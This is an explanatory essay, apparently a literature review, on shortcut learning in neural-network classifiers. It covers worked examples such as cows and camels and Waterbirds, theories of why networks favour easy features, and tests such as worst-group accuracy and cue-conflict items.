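# Shortcut learning in binary classification, and whether training on more categories prevents it

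## Binary classification and what counts as a shortcut

Binary classification is the task of sorting examples into two categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, or cows and camels. A classifier is any system that does the sorting. In machine learning, a classifier usually learns its rule from a training set, in which every example is labelled with its category. A training procedure adjusts the classifier until its answers mostly agree with the labels. An example's features are the properties that a classifier can use. In a photograph, these might include the outline of an animal, the texture of its coat and the colour of the ground it stands on.

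Whoever builds the training set normally has a distinction in mind, the intended concept, and hopes that the labels convey it. The labels carry less than that. They fix which examples go together, and any feature that happens to separate the two groups will reproduce them. A shortcut is a rule that does well on the training data and on similar test data, but fails when an incidental correlation breaks. (The psychologists Jensen and Altschul speak of a tailor-made classifier, meaning one that has learned only what separates its two training categories.)

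Two categories may be too few to prevent shortcuts, since almost anything can differ between two groups. Does training one learner to distinguish three or more categories at once prevent it from relying on shortcuts? Do more varied examples within each category prevent this reliance?

### Cows and camels

The standard illustration is a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). A neural network is trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. It learns to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, and then misclassifies cows on a beach.

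This was a thought experiment, but some later papers treat it as a result. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for instance, attributes the cow and camel network to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). That paper's evidence about cows is a figure with three photographs and the labels that a commercial image-labelling service gave them. The service labelled an animal in an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but did not include cows in its top five labels for two pictures taken at the seaside. The classifiers that Beery and colleagues trained themselves sorted wild animals, and I found no camels among them.

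Suppose an invented dataset has 1,000 photographs of cows and 1,000 of camels, with 95% of each category on its usual background. Then 950 cows are on grass and 50 on sand, and 950 camels are on sand and 50 on grass. A rule that uses only the background (green means cow, beige means camel) gets 1,900 of the 2,000 right.

The usual way to check a classifier is to test it on labelled photographs held back at random from training. This is an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test, meaning the test examples are new but come from the same distribution as the training examples. About 95% of the held-back cows also stand on grass, so the background rule again scores about 95%, which most people would consider a good result.

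Now suppose the test photographs differ systematically from the training photographs, which is called a distribution shift. If half the animals of each category stand on each background, the background carries no information about the category, and the rule scores 50%, the same as chance. If every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, it scores 0%. A rule based on the animal's shape would do equally well on all of these tests, provided the animals look the same. Shape is a core feature here, meaning that it is part of the intended concept and still predicts the category when circumstances change.

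Arjovsky and colleagues also point out that randomly splitting the data destroys evidence. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference is a hint that grass has little to do with what makes something a cow. Pooling the two collections in equal parts and shuffling them before the split removes that hint, because cows then stand on grass in 85% of the photographs in both the training and test sets.

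Beery and colleagues measured such an effect in real photographs, taken by 20 fixed, motion-triggered cameras in the American Southwest. Their network, which sorted animals into 15 classes, misclassified 19.06% of images from camera locations used in training and 41.04% of images from new locations. Scenery, the shortcut in the cow and camel example, probably accounts for only part of this gap. When they cropped each photograph to a box around the animal, which removes most of the scenery, the error rate still more than doubled between familiar and new locations, from 8.14% to 19.56%. Lighting and camera type also differ between sites.

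### Sorting rules by where they work

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by the data on which they succeed. Of all possible rules, some solve the training set, some of those also solve an i.i.d. test, and some of those still work under a distribution shift. Here is the scheme applied to the cows and camels, with the generous assumption that shape always identifies the animal.

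| Decision rule | Training set | i.i.d. test | Backgrounds balanced | Backgrounds swapped | Place in the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four legs means cow | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Not a solution |
| Look the photograph up in a memorised list, otherwise guess | 100% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | Overfitting |
| Green means cow, beige means camel | 95% | about 95% | 50% | 0% | Shortcut |
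| Cow shape means cow, camel shape means camel | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Intended solution |

The table separates shortcuts from overfitting because people often confuse the two. A classifier overfits when it learns peculiarities of its particular training examples, and an ordinary held-out test detects this. The background rule passes that test. More photographs from the same source reduce overfitting, since a peculiarity of 2,000 photographs is unlikely to survive in 200,000, but they don't remove the background shortcut, because the larger collection has the same 95% in it. Geirhos and colleagues similarly say that shortcut opportunities in real datasets do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude.

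They also trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When location no longer matched category, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had been classifying the objects by location and ignoring their appearance.

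At least three rules solve the i.i.d. version of this task: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The pixel-counting rule would fail a test with randomised object sizes, but the location rule would still score perfectly. Evidence that a rule works under shift therefore applies only to the shifts tested.

### When several rules fit equally well

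In the star and moon pictures, shape and location both predict the label perfectly. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a companion essay by three of the same researchers, concludes that the training setup gives no reason to expect a network to learn to use one rather than the other. This is an example of underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline (the data, the type of model and the training procedure) underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which one training produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the network's random starting weights.

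They demonstrated this by training fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, that differed only in their random seed. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

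Pixelation tests general robustness and doesn't isolate a shortcut. Their language experiment comes closer to doing so. They trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, that differed only in random seeds, and used each one to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings from all 100 correlated with human ratings about equally well (0.87 to 0.90). Then they used each version to compare sentences about a man or a woman with sentences about someone in a given profession, and measured how strongly its ratings correlated with the actual share of women in that profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, so the training task did not determine how much a version relied on a gender shortcut.

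A shortcut is a kind of rule, whereas underspecification is a condition of the training setup, and each can occur without the other. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard epidemic model to show underspecification without a shortcut. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.3 per day if β = 0.5 per day and D = 5 days, and also if β = 0.4 per day and D = 10 days. Both settings therefore fit data from the first weeks equally well, but their later forecasts diverge. In the paper's simulation, two equally good fits predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The early data don't determine which setting is right, and no incidental feature is involved.

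Shortcuts arise without underspecification when the core feature is imperfect. Suppose many of the photographs are blurred, so that shape indicates the right animal only 90% of the time, while the background still matches in 95% of cases. Suppose also that the two kinds of error are independent and that cows and camels are equally common. If a photograph shows an apparent cow shape on sand, the odds in favour of cow are 9 to 1 from the shape and 1 to 19 from the background. These multiply to 9 to 19, so "camel" is the better guess. The background is likewise the better guide in every other photograph where the two features disagree. The most accurate rule for this distribution therefore ignores shape, and a training procedure that finds this rule has met the objective it was given.

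D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure structural. In their medical example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things the images don't show, so the most accurate predictor on that data has to use the ink.

In principle, retraining can show whether the data force the shortcut or the task is underspecified. Every copy of the network should have the same defect if the data force it, while the copies should differ if the task is underspecified. I'd put less weight on agreement between copies, because it may reflect a preference of the learner. The star and moon task, for example, can be solved by shape or by location, but a network can still favor location because of how it is built. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which responds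 to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears, could not have taken that shortcut.

### When the background is good evidence

The background rule for the blurred photographs may not count as a shortcut. If the photographs keep coming from the same source, it is the best rule available, and a person sorting them would use the grass too. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved a version of this for regression models by deriving a trade-off which implies that spurious correlations can improve performance on data like the training data.

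Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends partly on where the classifier will be used. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals partly by recognising the hospital, for example from a metal token that appears on the scan. Pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others, and a doctor who knew the local rate would be right to take it into account. At a new hospital the token doesn't help, and the network performed surprisingly poorly there.

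The other part depends on the intended concept. If every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, an ecologist could use the same photographs, grouped the same way, to train a classifier to tell pasture from desert. The landscape would then be the core feature and the animal the shortcut, and a rule that detects cows would fail on a pasture without them. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

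Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observe that the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. They list three in use: a feature that fails under distribution shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, or a feature that tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. The causal definition is close to what statisticians mean by a spurious correlation, which Ye and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, describe as a relationship that is coincidental or due to some outside variable.

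But a correlation can be dependable without being causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. The moon drives both and neither causes the other, but the brightness of the night is still a reasonable guide to the tide.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines shortcuts by comparing training with deployment. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, where the spurious part adds information about the label beyond the core part in training but adds none in deployment. This definition captures structural failures, such as the surgical ink and the blurred photographs, but misses underspecified ones, such as the stars and moons. In that example, shape alone determines the label, so location adds no information even in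 training and does not count as spurious, although the network used it.

In practice, researchers mostly use judgement to decide what counts as a shortcut. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that only 4% relied on a causal account of spuriousness. The most common criterion was whether a correlation generalises to unseen data (44%), followed by whether it is relevant to the task (36%). They also found that researchers rarely specify which data a correlation has to generalise to. This matters because any correlation fails in some imaginable dataset, so a classifier that had to work on all of them could use no features. Calling a feature a shortcut therefore requires specifying the concept the trainer wanted the classifier to learn and the conditions in which it has to work.

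## Why networks settle on the easiest predictive feature

The labels can't explain why the network in the star and moon task used location instead of shape, so the explanation must involve the network and how it learns. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how well the feature on its own predicts the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a given learner can extract and use the feature, regardless of how well the feature predicts the label. A network may rely on the less predictive of two features because it is more available.

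### Varying availability and predictivity separately

Hermann and colleagues generated artificial examples from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each number follows a bell curve centred above zero for one category and the same distance below zero for the other, so its sign indicates the category. A feature's predictivity is the probability that this sign matches the category. With a standard deviation of 1, a centre 1.28 from zero gives a predictivity of 90%, and a centre 1.04 from zero gives 85%.

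Each of the two numbers was multiplied by an availability factor and then by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space. The input was the sum of the two resulting vectors. A factor of 64 makes a feature a much larger part of the input but doesn't change its predictivity, because multiplying a number by 64 never changes its sign.

Even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut here, since two imperfect indicators can be better than one. With predictivities of 90% and 85%, and the correlation of 0.6 that the experiments used, the best classifier gives the core number about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. The researchers therefore measured each network against this ideal. They tested the network on 900 points covering all combinations of the two numbers and compared its answers with those of a shortcut-only rule and a core-only rule. The network's reliance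 on the shortcut is its agreement with the shortcut-only rule minus its agreement with the core-only rule, on a scale from −1 to +1. Its shortcut bias is its reliance minus the ideal classifier's reliance.

When the core feature and the shortcut both had a predictivity of 90%, networks relied more on whichever was more available. They even relied more on a less predictive shortcut than on the core feature if the shortcut was available enough. One such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Bias was greater in deeper networks. Linear networks, which compute only weighted sums of their inputs, had little bias, but adding just one hidden layer of ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) or Tanh units (which squeeze values into the range from −1 to 1) produced it.

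One explanation for the difference comes from an analysis of very wide networks using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. The kernel stays nearly constant as such a network trains, which makes the mathematics tractable. The analysis proves that a linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their availability. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of availability factor and distance from zero. It is therefore more sensitive to a shortcut with 85% predictivity than to a core feature with 90% once the shortcut's availability factor is more than about 1.24 times the core feature's, which is the ratio of their distances from zero (1.28/1.04).

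That threshold is a rough guide at best. The proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that examples lie very close to their category's centre. It also shows only the direction of the bias, not its size. The difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so it may be very small near the threshold.

The same pattern appeared in pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square of varying sizes, whose colours carried the two features. ResNet-18, a small image network, relied too much on the larger object, even when its colour was less predictive. They also used Waterbirds, a set of photographs of water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time. Making the background more predictive lowered accuracy on photographs where bird and background disagreed, by much more than it would have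 for an ideal classifier. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or taking out its colour raised accuracy on these photographs. A background may therefore be a common shortcut partly because it fills much of the picture.

### Simplicity bias

A feature's availability depends on the simplicity of the rule it requires as well as on its size. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) had studied this simplicity earlier, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured it by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of the feature. For their simplest feature, one category has high values and the other has low values, so one cut-off is enough. For a more complex feature, the two categories alternate in five bands, so the rule needs four cut-offs.

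The main artificial dataset had 50 features, one simple and 49 with five bands, and each feature predicted the label perfectly. Networks used only the simple one. Shuffling the values of the other 49 between examples left the outputs almost unchanged, while shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to 50%. The networks could have learned the banded features, since networks learn such features quickly under ordinary training when no simpler one is present.

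They then added noise to the simple feature, so that the best rule based on it was right only 95% of the time, while a rule based on any one of the banded features could still reach 100%. The networks continued to use only the simple feature. This shortcut reduced accuracy even on an i.i.d. test, unlike the one with the blurred cows and camels, where the background was the better guide.

Shah and colleagues found the same behaviour in networks trained on images that stacked a handwritten digit above a photograph. One category paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. The networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. Combining several networks and training on deliberately perturbed inputs, two common ways to make networks more robust, did not help on their datasets.

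All this evidence comes from datasets built to contain a simple feature and a complex one. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute the reliance on such datasets to the lack of a general definition of a feature. They rigorously define simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer and report that such networks have it.

### Gradient starvation

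A network can ignore a useful feature once it has found another, partly because some examples influence training more than others.

In a binary task, a network outputs a number whose sign gives the category. The margin m on an example is the size of this number, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Training usually minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−m), which shrinks as the margin grows. Each training step updates the network using the gradient of this loss, in which each example has a weight of 1/(1 + e^m). This weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, so examples that the network already gets right with confidence contribute almost nothing.

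Take the 2,000 photographs of cows and camels again, and suppose that every animal's shape is clear:

1. At the start, all margins are near 0 and every photograph has a weight of 0.5. Each one pulls the network towards using shape, with a total pull of 1,000.
2. The background is more available, so the network picks it up first, and the margins grow.
3. As the margins grow, the weights shrink. Shape has to be learned from the same photographs, so the pull towards shape shrinks too.

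If the background matched the animal in every photograph, the total pull towards shape would fall to about 13 by the time the margins reached 5, and the network would learn almost nothing more about shape. With the 95% match of the original example, a background-only rule stops improving at a margin of 2.94. Each of the 1,900 typical photographs then has a weight of 0.05, and each of the 100 exceptions has a weight of 0.95. Each group has a total weight of 95, and the two pull the background rule in opposite directions, so they cancel. Both groups pull towards shape, however, for a total of 190, so the exceptions preserve about a fifth of the original pull.

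*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for when frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They defined a feature's strength using the neural tangent kernel, and said that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a wide network with two features of unequal strength, provided that training links the two.

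One demonstration uses two groups of points in a plane. In one version, separating the groups requires a curved boundary, and a network with 500 hidden units learns to use both the horizontal and the vertical position. In the other, a small shift opens a narrow gap that a straight line can pass through. The network then uses only the horizontal position, and its boundary runs very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation (penalties or random disruptions meant to prevent overfitting) did not change this.

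A penalty on large outputs, which Pezeshki and colleagues call spectral decoupling, did help. In their equations, this penalty removes the link between the features, and in the demonstration the network learned the curved boundary again. They also point out that starvation can be useful, because ignoring weaker features protects the network from overfitting if the dominant feature remains reliable in the test data.

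The proof covers only binary tasks, but Pezeshki and colleagues expect gradient starvation in tasks with more categories as well, and support this with experiments. The same mechanism can also operate with ten categories, because a confident correct answer still produces a small gradient.

### The race at the start of training

Starvation depends on which feature the network learns first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) derives a simple condition for which feature that is. Let b_c be the strength of the core feature, b_s the strength of the shortcut, and a the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. The label y and the shortcut's value s are each either +1 or −1. The core feature always agrees with the label.

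At the start of training, the network's average output is 0, so each example has an average gradient weight of 1/2. The output for a given input then changes at a rate equal to half the average, over all training examples, of each example's label times its kernel similarity to that input.

For the core feature, the similarity between a training example and another example is b_c times the product of their labels. Multiplying this by the training example's label gives b_c times the other example's label, because a label times itself is always 1. The core part of the output therefore moves towards the correct label at a rate of b_c/2.

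For the shortcut, the similarity is b_s times the product of the two shortcut values. The product s × y is +1 when the shortcut and label agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average over the training set is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. The shortcut part of the output therefore moves towards the label the shortcut indicates, at a rate of b_s(2a − 1)/2.

The two rates add up when the shortcut agrees with the label and oppose each other when it doesn't. The shortcut wins the early race if

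b_s(2a − 1) > b_c.

Suppose a = 0.95 and b_c = 1. If b_s = 2, the left side is 1.8 and the shortcut wins. The margin grows at a rate of 1.4 on typical examples but falls at a rate of 0.4 on exceptions, so the network at first gets worse at the exceptions. If b_s = 1, the left side is 0.9, the core feature wins, and the margin on exceptions grows at a rate of 0.05. A shortcut with b_s = 2 wins whenever it agrees with the label in more than 75% of examples, but one with b_s = 1 can never win, because 2a − 1 is at most 1.

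The condition multiplies a measure of availability, b_s, by a rescaled measure of predictivity, 2a − 1. Hermann and colleagues' result for ReLU networks has a similar form. In both, high enough availability can make up for a shortcut's lower predictivity.

The condition covers only the start of training, so it doesn't show that the network will still rely on the shortcut at the end. It also assumes that separate parts of the network process the two features, which ordinary networks don't guarantee. Fazla and Hashemi leave the strengths as unknown quantities, so predicting the outcome for a real dataset first requires a way to measure them. They do report the predicted order in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, where the output due to the background settled much faster than the output due to the bird.

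### A proof that covers the whole of training

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows a network from its random starting weights to the end of training, without treating it as approximately linear. The network classifies strings of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR), so neither entry alone gives any information about the label. The third entry is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in all but a small minority of examples. The remaining entries are random.

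In a network with one hidden layer, training has two main phases. First, the part of the network that responds to the third entry grows exponentially and outgrows the rest. Then the margins on typical examples become large, so their gradients shrink and the XOR rule remains suppressed. This second phase is an example of gradient starvation in a network that can learn new features.

By the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on examples where it disagrees. Without the shortcut, the same amount of training data would have been roughly enough to learn XOR.

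The theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the strings get longer. This is a severe condition, and the result may not hold without it. For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR too. It keeps the shortcut as well, in a separate group of units. (Methods that retrain only a network's last layer assume that both features are present in this way.)

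So a network that learns a shortcut early may rely on it permanently or only temporarily, depending on how many exceptions there are. This is consistent with the cow and camel calculation, where the pull towards shape almost vanished with a perfect shortcut but remained substantial with 5% exceptions.

### Do linear networks take shortcuts?

Hermann and colleagues found little shortcut bias in linear networks. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They object to the assumption that examples lie very close to the centre of their group, because real examples are widely scattered.

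Lim and colleagues break a network's output into the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which are patterns of output that training fits at different speeds. Training fits a pattern faster if it has a larger eigenvalue. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, training has removed only 37% of the slower pattern's error by the time it has removed 99% of the faster one's. Lim and colleagues proved that, in a linear network, patterns associated with large clusters of examples, such as images of cows on grass, have large eigenvalues.

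After training has finished, each cluster's influence on the network depends on its share of the examples and how much they vary around its centre. Suppose that 95% of examples belong to one cluster and 5% to another, with centres at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions. If the examples have a variance v around their centres, a cluster with share p gets a weight of p/(v + p). With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.83, so the small cluster has nearly as much influence as the large one. With a variance of 1, they are 0.49 and 0.05, so the large cluster has about ten times as much influence.

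The scatter matters, but it probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Hermann and colleagues assumed tight clusters only in their proof. The examples in their experiments were widely scattered, and linear networks still showed little bias. A more important difference may be how each group measures shortcut learning. Hermann and colleagues subtract the reliance an ideal classifier would have. Lim and colleagues do not, and their weights describe the best linear fit to the training distribution. Some of what Lim and colleagues call shortcut learning would therefore not count as shortcut bias on Hermann and colleagues' measure.

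They also disagree with accounts that blame the logistic loss and its tendency to increase margins. Their calculation uses squared error, which has no such tendency, and the imbalance still appears. They prove that a linear network approaches the squared-error solution as the output penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues gets stronger. Such a penalty can change how much a network relies on a shortcut, but it can't be expected to remove that reliance.

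Lim and colleagues checked the kernel account on a pretrained ResNet-18, using Waterbirds and a dataset of celebrity faces. The labels implied by the shortcut aligned more closely with the fastest-learned patterns than the true labels did. However, they identified these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own test predictions, so the check is less independent than if they had chosen the shortcuts in advance.

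### When more data removes a shortcut

A larger dataset from the same source still contains the same shortcut, but a network may stop relying on it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when this happens by treating learning as data compression. Imagine sending someone the labels for a set of photographs that they already have. You could send a rule for predicting the labels, plus whatever corrections the rule needs. A simple rule takes few bits to describe but may need many corrections. The total cost is

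cost of the rule + number of examples × correction cost per example.

A network is predicted to learn the rule that needs the fewest total bits to describe it and correct its errors. As the number of examples grows, the bits needed for corrections matter more relative to those needed to describe the rule.

In an invented example, three rules tell cows from camels. The background rule takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, so correcting its errors takes 0.286 bits per photograph. The shape rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and is right 98% of the time, so its corrections take 0.141 bits per photograph. A third rule also recognises each camera site and uses what is common there. It takes 10,000 bits to describe, but its corrections take only 0.05 bits per photograph.

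| Photographs | Background rule | Shape rule | Shape and site rule | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 386 bits | 1,141 bits | 10,050 bits | Background |
| 20,000 | 5,820 bits | 3,820 bits | 11,000 bits | Shape |
| 200,000 | 57,300 bits | 29,200 bits | 20,000 bits | Shape and site |

As the dataset grows, the network first drops a simple shortcut and later learns a complicated one, so it generalises best to new places at an intermediate dataset size. More data removes a shortcut only when a better rule makes fewer errors on that data. If the background had matched every animal, the rule based on it would have needed no corrections and would have remained the simplest overall at any dataset size.

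Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or larger than 5. The digit's colour was a simple shortcut, and a watermark in the last column of pixels was a complicated one. The feature networks relied on changed with dataset size at roughly the predicted points, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed switching points across all versions of the task. Making the colour less reliable made networks switch to digit shape earlier, and adding more watermark patterns was predicted to delay the switch to watermarks.

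The agreement is impressive, but the prediction relies on training networks as well as on the data. To estimate the difficulty of each rule, the researchers trained networks on one feature at a time and measured how quickly they learned it. The theory also assumes that a network uses one rule at a time, but the real networks shifted gradually from one feature to another.

Marty and colleagues' theory does not fit easily with the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks kept using a feature that was 95% accurate when features that were 100% accurate were available. Under the theory, the explanation would be a shortage of data, but Shah and colleagues describe exclusive reliance on the simplest feature as a general tendency of training. The kernel account of Lim and colleagues raises a different difficulty, because it assumes unlimited data and their linear networks still rely heavily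 on the shortcut. Marty and colleagues could reply that a linear network can't represent the better rule, and that their theory applies only to the choice among rules that the network can learn.

### Using a weak network to find shortcuts

If shortcuts are easy to learn, a network that can learn only easy patterns might reveal them. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a very simple solution to a hard problem is unlikely to work in all circumstances.

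One experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a separate binary classifier for each of the 45 pairs of categories. For each pair, 30% of the training images contained an artificial shortcut. In one version this was a line of three pixels in the top left corner, red for one category and blue for the other. In another it was a faint pattern of noise across the whole image.

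The researchers first trained a weak network with a single small convolutional layer. They then trained ResNet-56, a much larger network, weighting each image by the probability that the weak network assigned to the wrong answer. Images for which the weak network gave the right answer a high probability therefore had little influence on ResNet-56's training.

A simple classifier given only an image's weight could tell whether the image contained the shortcut line in 91.5% of cases. When the weights came from a full-sized network, accuracy fell to 70.0%, no better than always guessing "no shortcut", since 70% of the images had none. The full-sized network had learned the ordinary images as well as the ones with the line.

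After ordinary training, ResNet-56 did poorly on test images that carried the other category's shortcut. When it was trained with the weak network's weights, its accuracy was similarly high whether the shortcut was misleading, helpful or absent. In the helpful and absent cases, accuracy was slightly lower than after ordinary training. The method worked less well for pairs that were easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships, perhaps because the weak network could learn some of the real differences.

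A weak network's accuracy can reveal that a task contains a shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues took 200 categories of photographs and gave each category its own artistic style, which changed the texture of its images. When trained and tested on ordinary photographs, a weak network scored 8.5% and a larger one 41.4%. When trained and tested on the stylised versions, they scored 70.1% and 88.0%. The weak network's high score showed that the task had become too easy. When the researchers tested the networks trained on stylised images on ordinary photographs, both scored below 1%. The larger network had learned a shortcut despite having 200 categories to distinguish, because it could identify each category by its style.

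The method depends on choosing a network too weak to learn the core feature but strong enough to learn the shortcut, and Dagaev and colleagues know of no procedure that guarantees this. It also needs training images without the shortcut, which made up 70% of the images in their experiments. If every image had contained the coloured line, the weak network would have classified them all easily, and the weights it assigned to them could not have directed the larger network towards any other feature.

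## How to test which feature a classifier relies on

As the cow and camel example showed, a classifier that relies on a shortcut can pass an i.i.d. test. If two classifiers disagree only on photographs where the animal and background don't match, their i.i.d. scores can differ by at most the share of such photographs in the test set. If there are none, the scores are identical, however large the test set is.

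A test that can expose the shortcut needs examples in which the incidental feature is missing or points to the wrong category. One way to get them is to use data from a different setting, as Beery and colleagues did with new camera locations. This shows whether accuracy drops in the new setting, but not which feature caused the drop, because several may change together. More specific tests change only one known feature.

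### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Bird type and background together define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it is lowest.

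*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) gives the group sizes below. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) gives the accuracies of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50.

| Group | Training photographs | Share of training set | Accuracy of a background-only rule | Accuracy of ResNet-50 |
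|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 86.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 72.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 96.5% |

If we weight the groups by their share of the training set, the network's average accuracy is 98.1%, about 25 points above its worst-group accuracy. Waterbirds on land are such a small share that misclassifying all of them would lower the average by only 1.2 points.

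A random test set would also give an imprecise estimate of accuracy on this group. Among 5,000 photographs with the same proportions as the training set, about 58 would be waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 60% on those would have a standard error of about 6 points. Sagawa and colleagues therefore split each bird type evenly between backgrounds in the test set. This gives 642 waterbirds on land and reduces the standard error to about 2 points.

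Their own ordinarily trained network had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. It classified nearly all the training photographs correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so checking its accuracy on the exceptions in the training set would not have revealed the problem. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, average accuracy fell only to 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. After a single pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to the 95% and 0% that a rule using only the background would get.

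Those scores are now out of date. By 2024, LaBonte and colleagues had reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% with a newer image network, without giving it labels for each photograph's group. They removed landbirds until there were two for every waterbird, then sampled the two types equally often. Removing landbirds until the numbers were equal was harmful, because it kept only about 56 of the 184 landbirds shown on water. Choosing the two-to-one ratio did not require group labels, but they used a validation set that already had each type of bird split evenly between backgrounds. Methods that do use group labels had reached 91% to 93% by 2022, though none of the scores given here comes from a 2026 network.

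A classifier can have low worst-group accuracy for reasons other than a shortcut. In the table, accuracy drops by about 24 points when waterbirds are moved from water to land, but by 13 when landbirds are moved from land to water. The background is wrong in both cases, so something else must contribute to the difference. One possible cause is that only 23% of the training photographs show waterbirds, which makes "landbird" the safer guess. Comparing accuracy for the same bird type on two backgrounds is therefore better evidence of a background effect than the worst-group score alone. Both measures require that someone has already identified the incidental feature and labelled it in the test set.

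### Making two features disagree

A cue-conflict test uses items in which two features that agreed in training point to different categories. The two mismatched groups in Waterbirds contain such items, and researchers have used the same method to compare texture with shape.

A text classifier might learn to put Spanish code in category X and English prose in category Y. Language and type of text both predict the label perfectly, so the conflict items, where the two features predict different labels, are Spanish prose and English code. The test needs both kinds because a classifier may favor X whatever the input. Such a classifier would seem to rely on language if tested only on Spanish prose, and on type of text if tested only on English code.

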